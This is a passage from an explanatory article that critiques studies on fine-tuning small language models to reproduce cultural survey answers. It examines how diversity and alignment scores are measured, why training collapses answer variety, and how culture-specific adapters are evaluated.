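The corresponding figures for people were a diversity of 37.9, a 50.0% rate of choosing the most common answer, and 3.61 options per question. The collapse still occurred when the training data left out the United States and Australia, with diversity ranging from 0.5 to 10.6, so these two countries' answers can't be the cause.

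Because neighbouring answers earn partial credit, a diversity of 10 on a four-option scale could mean that 30% of pairs differ by one step. A diversity below 11 therefore doesn't imply a probability of more than 90% that two personas get identical answers, as Zhang and colleagues say it does. But Gemma's score of 0.5, in the version without the two countries, does mean that its personas' answers hardly differed.

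#### What the diversity score measures

The diversity score compares individuals from different countries, so it mixes differences between countries with differences between people. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of some practice. Two people from different countries disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and two people from the same country disagree with probability 0.48. Only the difference of 0.04 is due to the countries. Most of the human score of 37.9 may likewise be disagreement of the kind found within every country. Calculating the same score for pairs of people from the same country would show whether it is.

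Incorrect variety also raises the score, so a model that assigned answers to personas at random could score as high as people do. Among the six models before training, those with more diverse answers tended to match people less well (a correlation of −0.91), so some of the variety that training removed may have been error. Zhang and colleagues accept that more diversity is not always better.

Part of the trade-off comes from the alignment score itself. Suppose 60% of people in every country and every social group answer yes to a question. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them and has a diversity of 0. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of personas reproduces the human diversity of 48, but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals. The first model's alignment score is therefore eight points higher, although its answers have none of the human variety. A score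 that compares response distributions would instead favor the second model and rate it as a perfect match.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0, so each model always gave its most probable answer. If training taught a model that every persona has a 60% chance of saying yes, it would say yes every time, even though its option probabilities would match the population. Reading those probabilities would show whether the models lost the variety or whether it was only missing from their answers.

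#### Following the majority, or the middle

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in alignment to the trained models settling on the most common answer. On a question about attending religious services, for example, the trained models mostly gave the answer that 39% of people chose. Overall, nine of the twelve trained versions chose the most common answer more often than people did.

After training, Gemma gave nearly everybody the same answer to each question, and that answer was the most common human answer only 47.6% of the time. This is better than random guessing, which would be right about 30% of the time, but a model that had simply learned the majority's view would be right 100% of the time. One trained version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer to the religion question that only 6% of people had chosen.

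For questions with ordered options, the researchers suggest that models retreat to a moderate answer because it is close to most people's. Their example is how much people trust those of another nationality. Nearly all the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat". The alignment score that each answer would earn on this question is easy to calculate:

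| Answer | Share of people | Alignment score if always given |
|---|---|---|
| Trust completely | 3.9% | 48.7 |
| Trust somewhat | 53.8% | 79.5 |
| Do not trust very much | 26.9% | 74.3 |
| Do not trust at all | 15.4% | 51.3 |

"Do not trust very much" scores about 0.74: 0.269 for exact matches, two-thirds of 0.538 + 0.154 for answers one step away, and one-third of 0.039 for answers two steps away. The majority answer would have scored five points more, so neither following the majority nor maximising the score explains why the models chose this option.

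The training sample might explain it. Zhang and colleagues chose training respondents to get varied answers. In the training data for four-option questions, each position accounted for between 21% and 29% of the answers, so the most common answer in training may often have differed from the most common one in the population. They don't report the training answers for the trust question separately, so this is a guess.

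#### Whether training narrows the model internally

The researchers also suggest a deeper cause, which is that training squeezes many cultures into a small part of the model because neural networks tend to find simple solutions that use few independent directions (a "low-rank" bias). To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still on the list after training. The newly active neurons usually numbered less than half of the original set, and about a quarter for Qwen2.5.

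This shows that internal activity changed and narrowed at the same time as the answers did. It does not show which caused which, because a model that gives everybody the same answer may need fewer neurons. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis is not a rigorous causal test. Counting active neurons is also only a rough substitute for measuring rank. A useful control would train the same models on equally short answers about something unrelated to culture. If neuron activity narrowed just as much, competition between cultures for space would explain little of the change.

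#### Who loses

A higher average can also hide a loss for a particular group. Zhang and colleagues followed the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. Training on all 14 countries lowered Qwen2.5's alignment with this group from 51.5 to 37.6, but three of the six models matched it better. When the training data left out Americans and Australians, all six matched the group less well than before training. Because the researchers picked the group for its low scores, its results are weak evidence of how Nigerians in general fared.

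The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on rewards or on preferences between replies might preserve more variety or less. All six models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

### Keeping both the match and the variety

Separate adapters might preserve differences between countries but flatten opinion within each country even more. In the example of two countries with 60% and 40% approval, if each adapter learned only its country's majority answer, one would always output yes and the other would always output no. The countries would look completely opposed, and the minority view in each would disappear. Zhang and colleagues trained only joint models, so their results don't show whether real adapters behave this way.

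CultureSPA's joint training improved the match with survey answers and made the pattern of similarities between countries more realistic. In the WVS data, countries fall into two broad groups, with North America, Western Europe and Oceania in one and the remaining countries in the other. The model's answers blurred these groups before training and separated them more clearly afterwards. This result may differ from the flattening result because CultureSPA kept only training answers that changed when the prompt named a culture. A version trained on answers that did not change matched some Western countries better and African and Asian ones worse. However, CultureSPA did not measure variety within countries.

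Adilazuarda and colleagues tested a remedy on both performance and distinctiveness. They added NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories illustrating them, to the survey data. Their distinctiveness score divides each adapter's result on its own culture by the best result of any adapter on that culture, then averages these ratios:

| Model | Distinctiveness, survey only | Distinctiveness, with stories | F1, survey only | F1, with stories |
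|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

(Llama's F1 score differs slightly from the 28.0 the paper gives elsewhere for the same training.) Llama improved greatly on both measures, while the other two models hardly changed. Adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama's distinctiveness back down to 0.76 and put the other two models below their survey-only scores, so more cultural material does not always help.

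The distinctiveness score is a poor test for flattening because ten identical adapters would each equal the best result on every culture, giving a perfect score of 1. Qwen's high score could therefore mean that its adapters are well specialised or that they barely differ. A better test would measure how much an adapter's result falls on another culture's texts, and how much its answers vary across personas from the same country.
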